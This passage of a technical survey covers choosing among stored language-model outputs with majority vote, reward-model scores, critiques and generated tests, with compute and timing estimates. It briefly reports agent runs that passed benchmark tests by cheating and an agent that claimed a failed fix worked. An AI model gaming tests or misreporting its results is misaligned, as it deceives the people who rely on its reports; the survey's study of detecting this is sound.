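Best-of-N uses only the top score, so a single wrong output with an inflated score can make it fail, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. A vote is much less sensitive to this. Suppose 20 of 32 outputs give the correct answer with an average score of 0.6, and one gives a wrong answer with a score of 0.99. Best-of-N may well return the wrong answer. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer, so the correct answer wins with 12 against 0.99.

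*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how quickly scoring errors hurt best-of-N. It used a fixed pool of 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K problems, from a model with about 1 billion parameters that was right 20.9% of the time. Choosing with a perfect checker gave 77.2%, the oracle accuracy, and majority vote gave 45.5%. Reversing a random 10% of the checker's verdicts lowered best-of-32 accuracy to 53.1%. Reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%, well below majority vote, and reversing 50% made it no better than a random pick.

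Much of the accuracy lost to wrong verdicts is lost on hard problems, where few solutions are correct. If only one of 32 solutions is correct and 10% of verdicts are wrong, about three incorrect solutions pass on average. Picking at random among the solutions that pass then finds the correct one only about 27% of the time. This example simplifies by assuming that errors are random, whereas a learned scorer tends to overrate particular kinds of wrong answer. Voting doesn't help if many outputs share a wrong answer and the scorer overrates all of them.

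A larger general-purpose reward model does not necessarily choose much better. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used several reward models alone to choose from 32 solutions to each MATH500 problem. Skywork-V2-Llama-8B reached 54.4% accuracy, and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large, reached 54.6%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores the steps of maths solutions, reached 65.2%.

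Votes and scores tend to fail on different problems, so combining them helps. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares majority vote with a learned scorer on pools of 32 solutions. On GSM8K, 472 pools contained both correct and incorrect solutions. Across these pools, the scorer was right 76.5% of the time and majority vote 75.4%. In the 331 pools where most solutions were correct, majority vote was right 99.7% of the time and the scorer 92.7%. In the other 141, majority vote was right only 19.3% of the time, while the overall figures imply about 38% for the scorer.

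The ideal combination would follow the vote in the first group and the scorer in the second. A weighted vote only approximates this, since the scores change the result only when the vote is close. If correct outputs score 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.5, the scores can reverse a vote of 13 to 10 against the correct answer, but not one of 15 to 10.

If the scorer is very good, the vote may be unnecessary. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver builds a target number from given numbers, the same study's scorer almost matched or beat majority vote in both groups and cut the overall error from 24.7% to 3.1%. In such cases, adding votes could make the choice worse.

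*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can keep making the wrong choice however large the pool, even when every score is exact. Suppose the best answer has a true quality of 1 and appears in 10% of samples, while a mediocre answer has a quality of 0.5 and appears in 30%. They add an average of 0.10 and 0.15 per sample to their totals, so with enough samples the mediocre answer wins almost every time. Best-of-N with exact scores would choose the best answer whenever the pool contained it. The example depends on partial credit. If every wrong answer scored exactly zero, wrong answers would add nothing to their totals, and weighted voting would return a correct answer whenever the pool contained one.

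*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compares five verifiers on one fixed pool of candidates for questions about video. Whether a verifier beat majority vote depended first on how much room the vote left for improvement, and then on the verifier's strength. According to the paper, a strong verifier can also beat the vote by solving the question itself instead of judging the candidates well. A lead over majority vote is therefore not enough to show that a model is good at selection.

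### Small pools favour the scorer

Voting needs enough outputs to have an advantage. With only two, majority vote is useless, because they either give the same answer or tie. A scorer can break the tie, and if the scores are positive, weighted vote and best-of-N always choose the same answer.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this changes as pools grow. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, which here are worked solutions by experts. Their scorer learns to distinguish two groups of solutions. The first contains expert solutions and the generator's own solutions that reach the same answer, and the second contains solutions with different answers and expert solutions that were deliberately corrupted. The scorer assigns a reward to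 each token, and the solution's score is an average of these rewards. Training uses the experts' final answers but requires no human preference labels or separate checker.

The selection rules were tested on generators fine-tuned on the expert solutions but not on the learned reward. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a single sample was correct 70.1% of the time. The table gives the improvement in percentage points with the scorer version whose training signal came only at the end of each solution.

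| Pool size | Majority vote | Scorer alone | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.3 | **+6.0** | **+6.0** |
| 3 | +7.5 | +8.1 | **+9.2** |
| 5 | +10.9 | +9.9 | **+12.3** |
| 8 | +13.0 | +10.5 | **+13.9** |
| 16 | +15.6 | +11.3 | **+16.4** |

The scorer alone beat majority vote with two or three solutions but did worse with five or more. The same shift occurs across all 18 comparisons, which cover three generators, three versions of the scorer, and two datasets (GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions). The scorer alone beat majority vote in every comparison with two solutions, but in only five of them with 16 solutions.

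Weighted vote was the best rule in 14 of the 18 comparisons with pools of 16. But its average lead over majority vote was only 0.8 points, and in three cases it was slightly behind. The scorer helped most when the pool held only a few samples per problem.

Fanconi and colleagues also tested the scorer on generators that had trained on its rewards. They report that when the scorer alone chose from 16 solutions, it beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored only 38.4% on GSM8K after training on the learned reward. Selection raised this to 55.7%, still far below the 70.1% that the ordinary fine-tuned version achieved with a single sample.

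### When there is no final answer to count

Majority vote, weighted vote and pessimistic selection all group outputs by final answer. They work for numbers, option letters and formulas if a program can recognise equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2. Two essays on the same prompt almost never match. When every output forms its own group, majority vote produces a tie. Weighted vote becomes best-of-N because each group's total is a single score, and pessimistic selection does too because every output has the same penalty. For essays, that leaves best-of-N and pairwise comparison, which lack the protection that votes provide.

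Voting also fails when a problem has many valid answers, because the correct outputs are divided among them. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) examines this for causal reasoning and runs every selector on the same stored candidates. Skywork Reward V2 8B picked a valid candidate 30.5% of the time and a language-model judge 27.4%. A symbolic checker that tested the reasoning without access to a target answer reached 42.1%. When rules can test whether an answer is valid, such a checker may be a better replacement for voting than a general reward model.

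For open-ended writing, the benefit of best-of-N depends on what makes a response good. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses per prompt from Qwen3-4B and selected one with an 8-billion-parameter discriminative reward model. On AlpacaEval, which consists mostly of open-ended requests, the selected response beat one from GPT-4.1-nano in 14.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, against 14.2% for a random pick. On IFEval, where a program can check whether a response follows instructions such as those on length or format, the share of prompts with every instruction followed rose from 66.5% to 76.5%.

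As judged by GPT-4.1, the pools contained better open-ended responses than the ones the discriminative scorer chose. A generative scorer of the same size, trained on the same data, was able to find them, and its choices won 20.0% of the AlpacaEval comparisons.

Srivastava and colleagues tested sequential pairwise comparison on 2,985 varied prompts, with Gemma-2-9B-IT as the generator and GPT-4 as the judge. They compared a standard reward model with their own, which they trained to ignore superficial features such as length. When the models chose from four responses, theirs won 28% of the time, lost 14%, and tied the rest. With 32 responses, it won 45% and lost 22%. The choice of reward model therefore matters more in larger pools, but the test didn't measure how much either model improves on a single response.

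### Code and agent runs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as running commands and editing files, and its trajectory is the record of those steps. Trajectories are long and rarely identical, so choosing between them first requires deciding what to compare. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) uses the large model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose among three runs. The model compares the final answers for search tasks, the submitted code changes for most programming tasks, and the complete trajectories for command-line tasks that leave no separate code change to extract.

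A selector that gives pass-or-fail verdicts also needs a rule for ties. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) takes the run with the highest confidence among those predicted to succeed, and picks at random if all are predicted to fail. Ties can be common even with numerical scores. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a scorer called SWE-RM gave the top score to more than one run on about 18% of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When it selected among runs by Nemotron 3 Ultra, its choices solved about 62% of the tasks, while an oracle would have solved at least 73%.

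Small scorers can still help with agent runs. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer on records of people working with coding agents. The training labels included 24 features of the agent's behaviour and sparse evidence of whether the work succeeded. When choosing from eight runs on SWE-bench, the scorer beat a random choice by 15.9 points. That figure covers only the tasks where reranking could change the result, so the gain over all tasks would be smaller.

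Most other recent results on stored trajectories come from large models. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) draws pools of one to ten runs from stored trajectories for 14 tasks, has a judge mark each run as pass or fail, and picks at random among the passes. A single run succeeded about 23% of the time. With ten runs, an agent judge using refined judging instructions reached 45.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a scoring rubric reached 38.4%, and GPT-5.2 fell slightly below the single-run rate. Because there were only 14 tasks, the exact ranking of judges is uncertain.

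Pairwise comparison has also improved results on agent runs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) runs a tournament in which a large model scores pairs of trajectories, judging each against three criteria and repeating the evaluation eight times. On one of its benchmarks, the success rate rose from 76.1% for a single run to 78.2%, about a quarter of the way to the oracle's 84.4%.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaces the single score with evidence. Separate agents propose and carry out checks on the claims behind each completed run, and they can abstain when the evidence is insufficient. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the method selected runs more accurately than the previous best method. It also found runs that had passed the benchmark's own tests by cheating, which a selector relying on those tests would have accepted.

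## What rescoring costs in compute and time

A small reward model can score a finished solution in a few hundredths of a second on a modern graphics processor (GPU), while a large reasoning model may take minutes to write one. The reward model has fewer parameters, so it does less arithmetic per token. It also processes all the tokens at once, which lets the GPU do that arithmetic much faster.

### Reading a text and writing one

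A GPU has to read every weight of the model from its memory to produce one token, and it can't start the next token until that one is finished. The generator in Montgomery and colleagues' tests was the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, which takes up about 65 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Their GPU, an Nvidia H100, reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the weights takes about 20 milliseconds per token. A 10,000-token solution therefore takes at least about 200 seconds, however fast the GPU does the arithmetic.

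When a model reads a finished text, the GPU uses each weight it fetches for every token in the text, so the speed of the arithmetic limits the speed of reading. *PrefillOnly* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes software built for this kind of work; engineers call the reading phase prefill. In a test of Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 with 2,048 tokens of input, a run that wrote 256 tokens took 1.5 times as long as a run that wrote one, which means that each written token took about four times as long as each read token. The gap was much wider in Montgomery and colleagues' tests, where a larger model wrote far longer texts.

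### Counting the operations

Montgomery and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations from a model's dimensions. Let $d$ be the length of the vector that represents each token, $m$ the width of the feed-forward block (the part of each layer that processes tokens separately), $L$ the number of layers and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Reading $T_{in}$ tokens and writing $T_{out}$ takes roughly

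$$\underbrace{L\,(8d^2+4dm)(T_{in}+T_{out})}_{\text{projections}} + \underbrace{4dL\left[\tfrac{T_{in}(T_{in}+1)}{2}+T_{in}T_{out}+\tfrac{T_{out}(T_{out}-1)}{2}\right]}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{2dV\,T_{out}}_{\text{output head}}.$$

The projections multiply each token's vector by the layer's weights, so their compute grows in proportion to the length of the text. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its compute grows with the square of the length. For a discriminative scorer, $V$ and $T_{out}$ are both 1, so the output head needs almost no compute.

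In a hypothetical example, the problem is 200 tokens long and the solution is 800. The 32-billion-parameter generator ($d = 5{,}120$, $m = 27{,}648$, $L = 64$, $V \approx 152{,}000$) processes the problem and generates the solution. The 1.5-billion-parameter scorer ($d = 1{,}536$, $m = 8{,}960$, $L = 28$) processes all 1,000 tokens. The table gives the compute in trillions of operations.

| Part | Generator | Scorer |
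|---|---|---|
| Projections | 49.7 | 2.07 |
| Attention | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Output head | 1.25 | almost 0 |
| Total | 51.6 | 2.16 |

Scoring a solution takes about a twenty-fourth as many operations as writing it, almost entirely because the scorer is smaller than the generator. If the generator read the same 1,000 tokens and returned one number, it would need 50.3 trillion operations, only about 2% fewer than it needs to write the solution. It would still take much less time, because it would read the tokens in one pass.

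The formula is for a feed-forward block with two weight matrices, but the Qwen models that the generator and scorer are based on have three. It also leaves out grouped-query attention, in which attention heads share some of their projections. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a count that includes this sharing. Making both corrections raises the projection compute of each model by about a quarter, so the ratio between the two models barely changes.

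Peng and colleagues prefer operation counts to timings because timings depend on hardware, batch size and parallelism. They counted operations to compare ways of ranking 100 search results with one model, Flan-T5-XL. Scoring each document separately gave a ranking quality of 0.650 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing every pair in both orders raised it to 0.713 but took about 190 times as many operations. A sorting algorithm that needed about 240 comparisons reached 0.705 with seven times as many operations as separate scoring. For a large pool, sorting is therefore a more practical way to use pairwise comparisons than comparing every pair.

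### Timings on one GPU

For 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem, generation took an average of $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ operations. Scoring them with the 1.5-billion-parameter model took $4.1 \times 10^{14}$, or 2.0% of that. Montgomery and colleagues also tested Heimdall, a generative scorer trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the solutions. One critique of each solution took $3.1 \times 10^{16}$ operations, more than generation and about 76 times as many as the small scorer.

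They then measured the average time per problem on a single H100, in seconds.

| Solutions | Generation | Scoring | Two critiques of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273.1 | 0.05 | 552.0 |
| 2 | 276.6 | 0.10 | 558.8 |
| 4 | 288.4 | 0.21 | 656.6 |
| 8 | 448.4 | 0.42 | 992.8 |
| 16 | 782.9 | 0.83 | 1,825.7 |
| 32 | 1,434.0 | 1.66 | 3,423.7 |
| 64 | 2,815.5 | 3.32 | 6,668.8 |
| 128 | 5,514.1 | 6.65 | 13,160.7 |

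At 32 solutions, scoring took 0.1% as long as generation but needed 2.0% as many operations. The percentages differ because the GPU carried out about 250 trillion operations a second while scoring but only 14 trillion while generating, when it spent most of its time moving data.

Generating four solutions took barely longer than generating one because the GPU used each read of the weights for all four. Beyond four, the time soon rose almost in proportion to the number of solutions, probably because the GPU ran out of memory. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. For this generator, a 10,000-token solution needs about 2.6 gigabytes of cache, and an 80-gigabyte H100 has at most 15 gigabytes free after loading the weights.

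A machine with more memory could generate more solutions at once, so the 0.1% figure partly reflects the choice to run a large generator on one GPU. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues used an H100 NVL, which has 94 gigabytes of memory, in an earlier version of the same study, *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*. Generating two solutions took 334 seconds on that GPU, longer than in the table, but generating 32 took 1,103 seconds, which was faster than in the table.

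Scoring takes a much larger share of the compute when the scorer is bigger than the generator. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) estimates that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 26 to 40 GPU-hours to write 168,448 programs, and that an 8-billion-parameter reward model needed 2 to 3 GPU-hours to score 42,496 of them. Per program, scoring took between a fifth and a half as much GPU time as writing. For maths, with a 7-billion-parameter scorer and generators of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the figure was about 7% to 13%. These figures are rough because Dughmi and colleagues did not log exact times.

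### What leaving out the reasoning saves

Montgomery and colleagues' scorer reads each solution without the private reasoning that came before it. Their totals and the formula above imply that the generator wrote about 10,700 tokens per solution and the scorer read about 5,100. Reading the reasoning too would have taken the scorer about 2.5 times as many operations, or 5% of the generation total instead of 2%.

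Even 5,100 tokens is long for a solution without its reasoning. The 16,000-token limit on responses may explain the length, because a response cut off during its reasoning has no end-of-reasoning marker, and the software may have kept the whole text.

The earlier version of the study used a 7-billion-parameter scorer that did read the reasoning. Scoring 32 solutions took 16.2 seconds, about ten times as long as with the later scorer. According to the formula, the larger model accounts for a factor of four to five and the longer text for a little over two. Scoring still added only 1.5% to the generation time. With pessimistic selection, the larger scorer's choices were correct 70.2% of the time on AIME 2025, compared with 69.1% for the smaller one. Part of that difference may come from a change in the penalty formula, so the larger scorer and longer text improved accuracy by about one point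 at most.

### When the pool already exists

If the outputs are already stored, generation is done, so the compute and time scoring takes relative to generation no longer matter. It is more useful to compare scoring with other things that could be done with the pool now. Scaling the times for 32 solutions linearly to a million gives these estimates.

| Task | Seconds per output | GPU-hours per million outputs |
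|---|---|---|
| Score with the 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.052 | 14 |
| Generate again with the 32-billion-parameter model | 44.8 | 12,400 |
| Write two critiques of each | 107 | 29,700 |

One H100 could score the million outputs in about 14 hours. It would need about 17 months to generate them again and more than three years to critique them. The benefit of scoring is its improvement over majority vote, which was 2.5 points on AIME 2025 with pessimistic selection.

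These estimates assume that the time per output stays constant, that the outputs are about as long as the AIME 2025 solutions, and that the GPU never waits for files or software. The first assumption is safe for scoring, because scoring time grew in proportion to the number of solutions, from 1 to 128. Output length affects the estimates more. At the same arithmetic speed, the 1,000-token text in the worked example would take 9 milliseconds, or 2.4 GPU-hours per million texts, although short texts may not keep the GPU fully busy. The 7-billion-parameter scorer that reads the reasoning would need about 140 GPU-hours.

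The figures for generation and critiques are probably too high for a well-equipped data centre, since they come from running a large model on a single GPU with little spare memory. Even if better hardware and software made generation ten times as efficient, it would still take more than 80 times as much compute as scoring.

### When written critiques pay

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether critiques are worth their cost compared with simply generating more solutions and taking a majority vote. They used the same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, as both generator and critic. A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ operations per token, so the total cost of $S$ solutions with $V$ critiques each is proportional to

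$$C(S,V) = S\,(1 + \lambda V),$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution. Their fine-tuned critics had $\lambda = 2$. At that ratio, 32 solutions with two critiques each cost as much as 160 solutions with none.

Earlier comparisons held the number of solutions fixed, which makes critiques look efficient. With Llama-3.1-8B on the MATH benchmark, generating 32 critiques per solution matched majority vote while using a quarter as many solutions, but Singhi and colleagues found that it took eight times as much compute once they counted the critiques. The table gives their results for several models.

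| Model | Benchmark | Compute to match majority vote | Compute for a larger gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |

On GPQA, Llama-3.3-70B needed 256 times the compute for a gain of 2.5%, which is one or two of the 64 questions tested. The pattern across models is more reliable than any single number, and in that pattern critiques were worth the extra compute only at large budgets, after majority vote had stopped improving. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, majority vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions.

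Critiques helped most on difficult problems, with relative improvements of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. A fine-tuned critic needed as little as a sixteenth of the compute of one that was only given instructions. As the compute budget $C$ increased, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of critiques per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, it is therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

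Montgomery and colleagues tested small discriminative scorers, which Singhi and colleagues did not. They found that on AIME 2025, combining such a scorer with the vote beat two critiques per solution at any budget below 22.5 minutes per problem. The lead was widest, at 15.3 points, with a budget of 13.8 minutes. That is only enough time to write one solution and critique it twice, so the critique method had no alternatives to select from, while the small scorer could be used to select from 16 solutions. At 15.7 minutes, which is enough for four solutions with critiques, the lead was only 2.8 points.

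In both studies, the alternative to generating critiques is generating more solutions. If the pool can't grow, for example because the generator is no longer available, critiques may be worth generating for hard problems on which the vote and the small scorer do poorly, even though they take more compute than the original solutions did.

### Programs and generated tests

For code, a common alternative to a reward model is to have a language model write tests and pick the program that passes the most. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, compare the two approaches. CodeScaler is a family of discriminative reward models that learned from programs labelled by reliable tests, and it scores a program without running it. With $N$ programs and $M$ generated tests, the time per problem is

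$$N\,T_{gen} + M\,T_{test} + N M\,T_{exec}$$

for the tests and

$$N\,T_{gen} + N\,T_{RM}$$

for the reward model. Here $T_{gen}$ is the time to write a program, $T_{test}$ the time to write a test, $T_{exec}$ the time to run one program on one test, and $T_{RM}$ the time to score one program.

Zhu and colleagues measured the selection stage on 467 CodeForces problems with one A100 GPU, using eight programs per problem. CURE, the method that writes tests, generated eight tests per problem.

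| Time in seconds | CURE | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 979.3 | none |
| Running programs | 516.7 | none |
| Scoring | none | 146.1 |
| Average per problem | 3.20 | 0.31 |

CodeScaler was about ten times as fast, and Zhu and colleagues report comparable accuracy. The measurement excludes the time to write the programs, which both methods share, so the speed-up for the whole process is smaller. The tenfold figure applies to a stored pool, where the programs already exist.

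Writing the tests takes about two-thirds of CURE's time, so if the tests are also stored, CodeScaler is only 3.5 times as fast as CURE. A larger pool also reduces CodeScaler's advantage, because it spreads the time spent writing tests over more programs. According to the formulas, the advantage would fall from about 10 times with eight programs to about 5 times with 32. Full test suites for contest problems can take far longer to run than these eight tests.

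A smaller scorer would be faster still but less accurate. Averaged over four benchmarks, the highest-scoring of eight programs was correct 44.2% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter CodeScaler, 39.8% with the 4-billion version and 38.2% with the 1.7-billion version. A general-purpose Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 41.2%, better than both smaller CodeScalers. Scoring a stored pool already takes little compute, so the compute saved by a smaller scorer often doesn't justify the lost accuracy.

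### Long outputs, memory and delay

The compute used by attention becomes important for long outputs such as agent trajectories. In the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, attention accounts for 4% of the operations at 1,000 tokens and 29% at 10,000, and it exceeds the projections' share at about 24,000. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens multiplies the total operations by 36. *MOCAP* (2026), a paper on hardware scheduling for one-pass workloads, gives 100,000 tokens as the upper end of practical inputs.

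Memory can limit rescoring before time does. Du and colleagues report that a 100,000-token text produces about 12 gigabytes of KV cache in Llama-3.1-8B. A scorer generates no text after its single pass, so it doesn't need the cache afterward. But discarding the cache increased the maximum input length only 1.6-fold, because the feed-forward blocks also create large temporary results. PrefillOnly therefore sends the text through those blocks in chunks, which doesn't change the result because they process each token separately. This raised the limit from 11,000 to 87,000 tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model on a 40-gigabyte A100.

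Batching greatly speeds up generation but does little for scoring long texts, because a single long text already keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. It probably helps more with short texts, since a few hundred tokens may not fill a large GPU. Batching can also delay scores. When Montgomery and colleagues' scorer processes 32 solutions one at a time, the first score is ready after 0.05 seconds and the average wait is 0.86 seconds. If one batch took the same total time, every score would arrive after 1.66 seconds.

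Because all outputs in a pool answer the same prompt, the scorer can save more compute by processing that prompt once and reusing the cached results. If the prompt is a 10,000-token document and the pool has 32 answers of 500 tokens each, the scorer processes 26,000 tokens instead of 336,000. This works only if the prompt comes first in the scorer's input and the pool's outputs are scored close together, before other work displaces the cache.

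The number of tokens outside the cache also predicts how long a request will take. Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.987 between the two for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. PrefillOnly uses this number to run short requests first, while making some allowance for requests that have waited a long time. Together with its memory savings, this scheduling let PrefillOnly handle 1.4 to 4 times as many requests per second as standard software without longer delays.

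Scoring takes the least compute when the scorer doesn't have to process the text. *HSRM* (2026) scores maths solutions from vectors that the generator computed while writing them, much as the small personalised rankers do. It has about 3,500 times fewer parameters than a 7-billion-parameter step scorer and needs roughly 100,000 times fewer operations per solution. On GSM8K it matched that scorer's accuracy with the larger generators tested. In both cases, the saving depends on having stored the vectors. Recomputing them with the 32-billion-parameter generator in the worked example would take about 23 times as many operations as running the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer.

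## Using scores to decide which outputs get an expensive check

Some checks are reliable but impractical to run on every output, such as running a large test suite on a program or asking an expert to read a proof. Reward-model scores can reduce the number of these checks in two ways. A pipeline can remove obvious failures with a quick partial check, then use the scores to choose among the remaining outputs without running the full check. Alternatively, it can rank all the outputs by score, run the full check on the highest-ranked ones first, and stop when one passes.

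### Filtering before ranking

*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering before ranking on four sets of Python problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 128 programs for each problem. The scorers were language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The pairs came from CodeContests, which contains programming-contest problems, and GSM8K, whose maths problems the generator solved by writing short programs. The scorers were not trained on the other two sets, HumanEval and MBPP, which consist of short function-writing tasks.

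The filter ran each program on the first ten tests for its problem, with a time limit of three seconds, and dropped any program that failed. The table shows the percent chance that the top-ranked of 64 programs from the pool was correct, with programs processed per second in brackets.

| Method | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B scorer alone | 5.3 (52) | 79.3 (145) | 66.0 (303) | 84.1 (265) |
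| 1.5B scorer alone | 6.3 (23) | 81.4 (64) | 69.7 (133) | 87.1 (114) |
| Ten tests, then 0.5B scorer | 17.5 (73) | 90.0 (135) | 85.2 (169) | – |
| Ten tests, then 1.5B scorer | 18.1 (66) | 90.1 (73) | 86.6 (121) | – |
| Full test suite | 20.7 (3) | 96.0 (22) | 90.0 (15) | 98.0 (88) |

A program counts as correct when it passes the full suite, so the last row also shows the oracle accuracy. GSM8K has no filtered results because each program has only one answer to check. On that dataset, the 1.5B scorer was only 1.3 times as fast as the check and 11 points less accurate, so it would be useful only if the answers were unknown.

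On CodeContests, ten tests followed by the 1.5B scorer nearly tripled the accuracy of the scorer alone and ran 22 times as fast as the full suite. On HumanEval, the same combination was only 3.3 times as fast as the full suite. The paper's main figures, 11.64 times the throughput and 8.26% lower accuracy, are averages, so they don't show this range. The 8.26% is also relative to the full suite's accuracy. On CodeContests, the 1.5B scorer's loss of 2.6 percentage points is a relative loss of 13%. Most of the final accuracy comes from the tests, since a vote among the surviving programs does about as well as the scorer.

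Filtering can make the pipeline faster or slower. If filtering takes time $t_f$ per program, scoring takes $t_s$, and the filter removes a share $\rho$ of the text, the average time per program changes from $t_s$ to

$$t_f + (1-\rho)\,t_s,$$

which is an improvement when $t_f < \rho\, t_s$. On CodeContests, the 1.5B scorer needs about 44 milliseconds per program. Ten tests take about 8 milliseconds and remove 93% of the text, which saves the scorer about 41. On MBPP, the 0.5B scorer needs only 3.3 milliseconds. The tests take 2.9 and save 1.3, so the filter slows the pipeline down, although it still raises accuracy by 19 points. These estimates are rough because the tests ran on more processor cores when no scorer was involved.

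Orlanski and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 CodeContests programs costs about $28 with the full test suite and $1.30 to $2.40 with tests followed by a scorer.

### Why filtering raises accuracy

A correct program passes every test unless it exceeds the time limit, so the filter rarely removes one. If the scorer's top choice is correct and finishes in time, it stays on top. The filter doesn't change the scores, so when the top choice is wrong, the result improves if the filter removes every wrong program ranked above the highest-ranked correct one. For example, if the scorer's order is wrong, wrong, correct, wrong, the first two programs must both fail a test.

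A syntax checker did not produce this gain. It removed only 1.3% of programs on average, and the scorer had already placed those near the bottom, at an average rank of 97 out of 128. A linter, which looks for suspicious code without running it, removed 2.6% and also hardly changed accuracy. Programs that failed the tests had an average rank of 65, which Orlanski and colleagues take as evidence that the scorer overranks them. This is weak evidence compared with the rise in accuracy, because on CodeContests the tests removed over 90% of the pool. The average rank of such a large group has to be near the middle, however good the scorer is.

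To find out which bugs the scorer missed, they examined programs that it ranked in its top 16 but that failed the first test. One typical mistake is writing `/` instead of `//` in Python. `/` gives a fraction and `//` rounds down to a whole number, so a binary search that computes its midpoint with `/` can fail when it uses the result as a list position. The scorer ranked one program with this mistake second in its pool. Across CodeContests problems with at least one correct program, the mistake appeared in 2.9% of all programs and 3.4% of the scorer's top 16, so the scorer did not penalise it. A correct program and a faulty one can differ by a single character, which makes them look nearly identical to a language model, but one test run reveals the difference.

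Some of the other listed patterns are less convincing as bugs. Loops that begin `while len(x)` are the most over-represented, at 46 times as common in the overrated programs as in correct ones, but they are valid Python, if clumsy. Next, at 40 times, is arithmetic on very large integers, which Python handles without overflow. These patterns may be signs of muddled code, but they do not explain why it fails.

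Orlanski and colleagues tried random sets of tests on programs from 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter generators. They measured a false positive rate of 80% to 86% with one test and 51% to 60% with ten. Given how many programs the tests remove, this rate must be the share of passing programs that are still wrong. The choice of tests mattered little, as the rate's standard deviation across random sets was at most 5 points within a problem.

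More than half of the programs that survive ten tests can therefore still be wrong. The scorer is one way to sort the survivors. Another is to run the full suite on them, which Orlanski and colleagues suggest but leave to future work. Their CodeContests timings imply that this would take about 31 milliseconds per program, compared with 339 for running the full suite on everything and 15 for ten tests followed by the 1.5B scorer. It would lose no accuracy. The true time is probably longer than 31 milliseconds, because programs that survive ten tests are less likely to crash early in the full suite. Where a full suite exists, the scorer should still be compared with this option as well as with running the full suite on every program.

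### Ranking before checking

A quick partial check isn't always available. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) points out that testing a change to a large software project may require setting up a separate sandbox for each task. Running one test then takes almost as long as running ten, so it makes more sense to rank the outputs before running any tests. The timings above come from single-file programs and don't include this set-up time.

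In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) used scores to choose which attempts to test on SWE-bench Verified. Their agent, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, made 26 attempts at each task. A 14-billion-parameter scorer read the record of each attempt and estimated the probability that it had succeeded. They tested only the highest-scoring attempts, using tests that included the project's existing ones and new ones written by another 32-billion-parameter model. They then ranked these attempts by the number of new tests passed. *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that tests can't separate attempts that pass the same number, so they used the scorer's estimate to break ties.

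A single attempt solved 34.4% of the tasks. Choosing among the 26 attempts with the scorer alone raised this to 42.8%, with tests alone to 43.7%, and with both to 51.0%. The oracle accuracy, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solved, was 64.4%. Most of the gain came from combining the two signals. The combination still reached 49.8% when every attempt was tested, so testing only the top-ranked attempts added 1.2 points, or six tasks out of 500.

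Jain and colleagues think the restriction helped because some generated tests are wrong. On a small share of tasks, up to 10% of the new tests passed incorrect changes and failed correct ones. Not running the tests on weak attempts gives such errors fewer chances to affect the result. The scorer can also err because it relies heavily on the agent's comments. Its accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it could read only the final code change. In one case, it approved a failed attempt in which the agent had said its fix worked.

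### When a check is worth its cost

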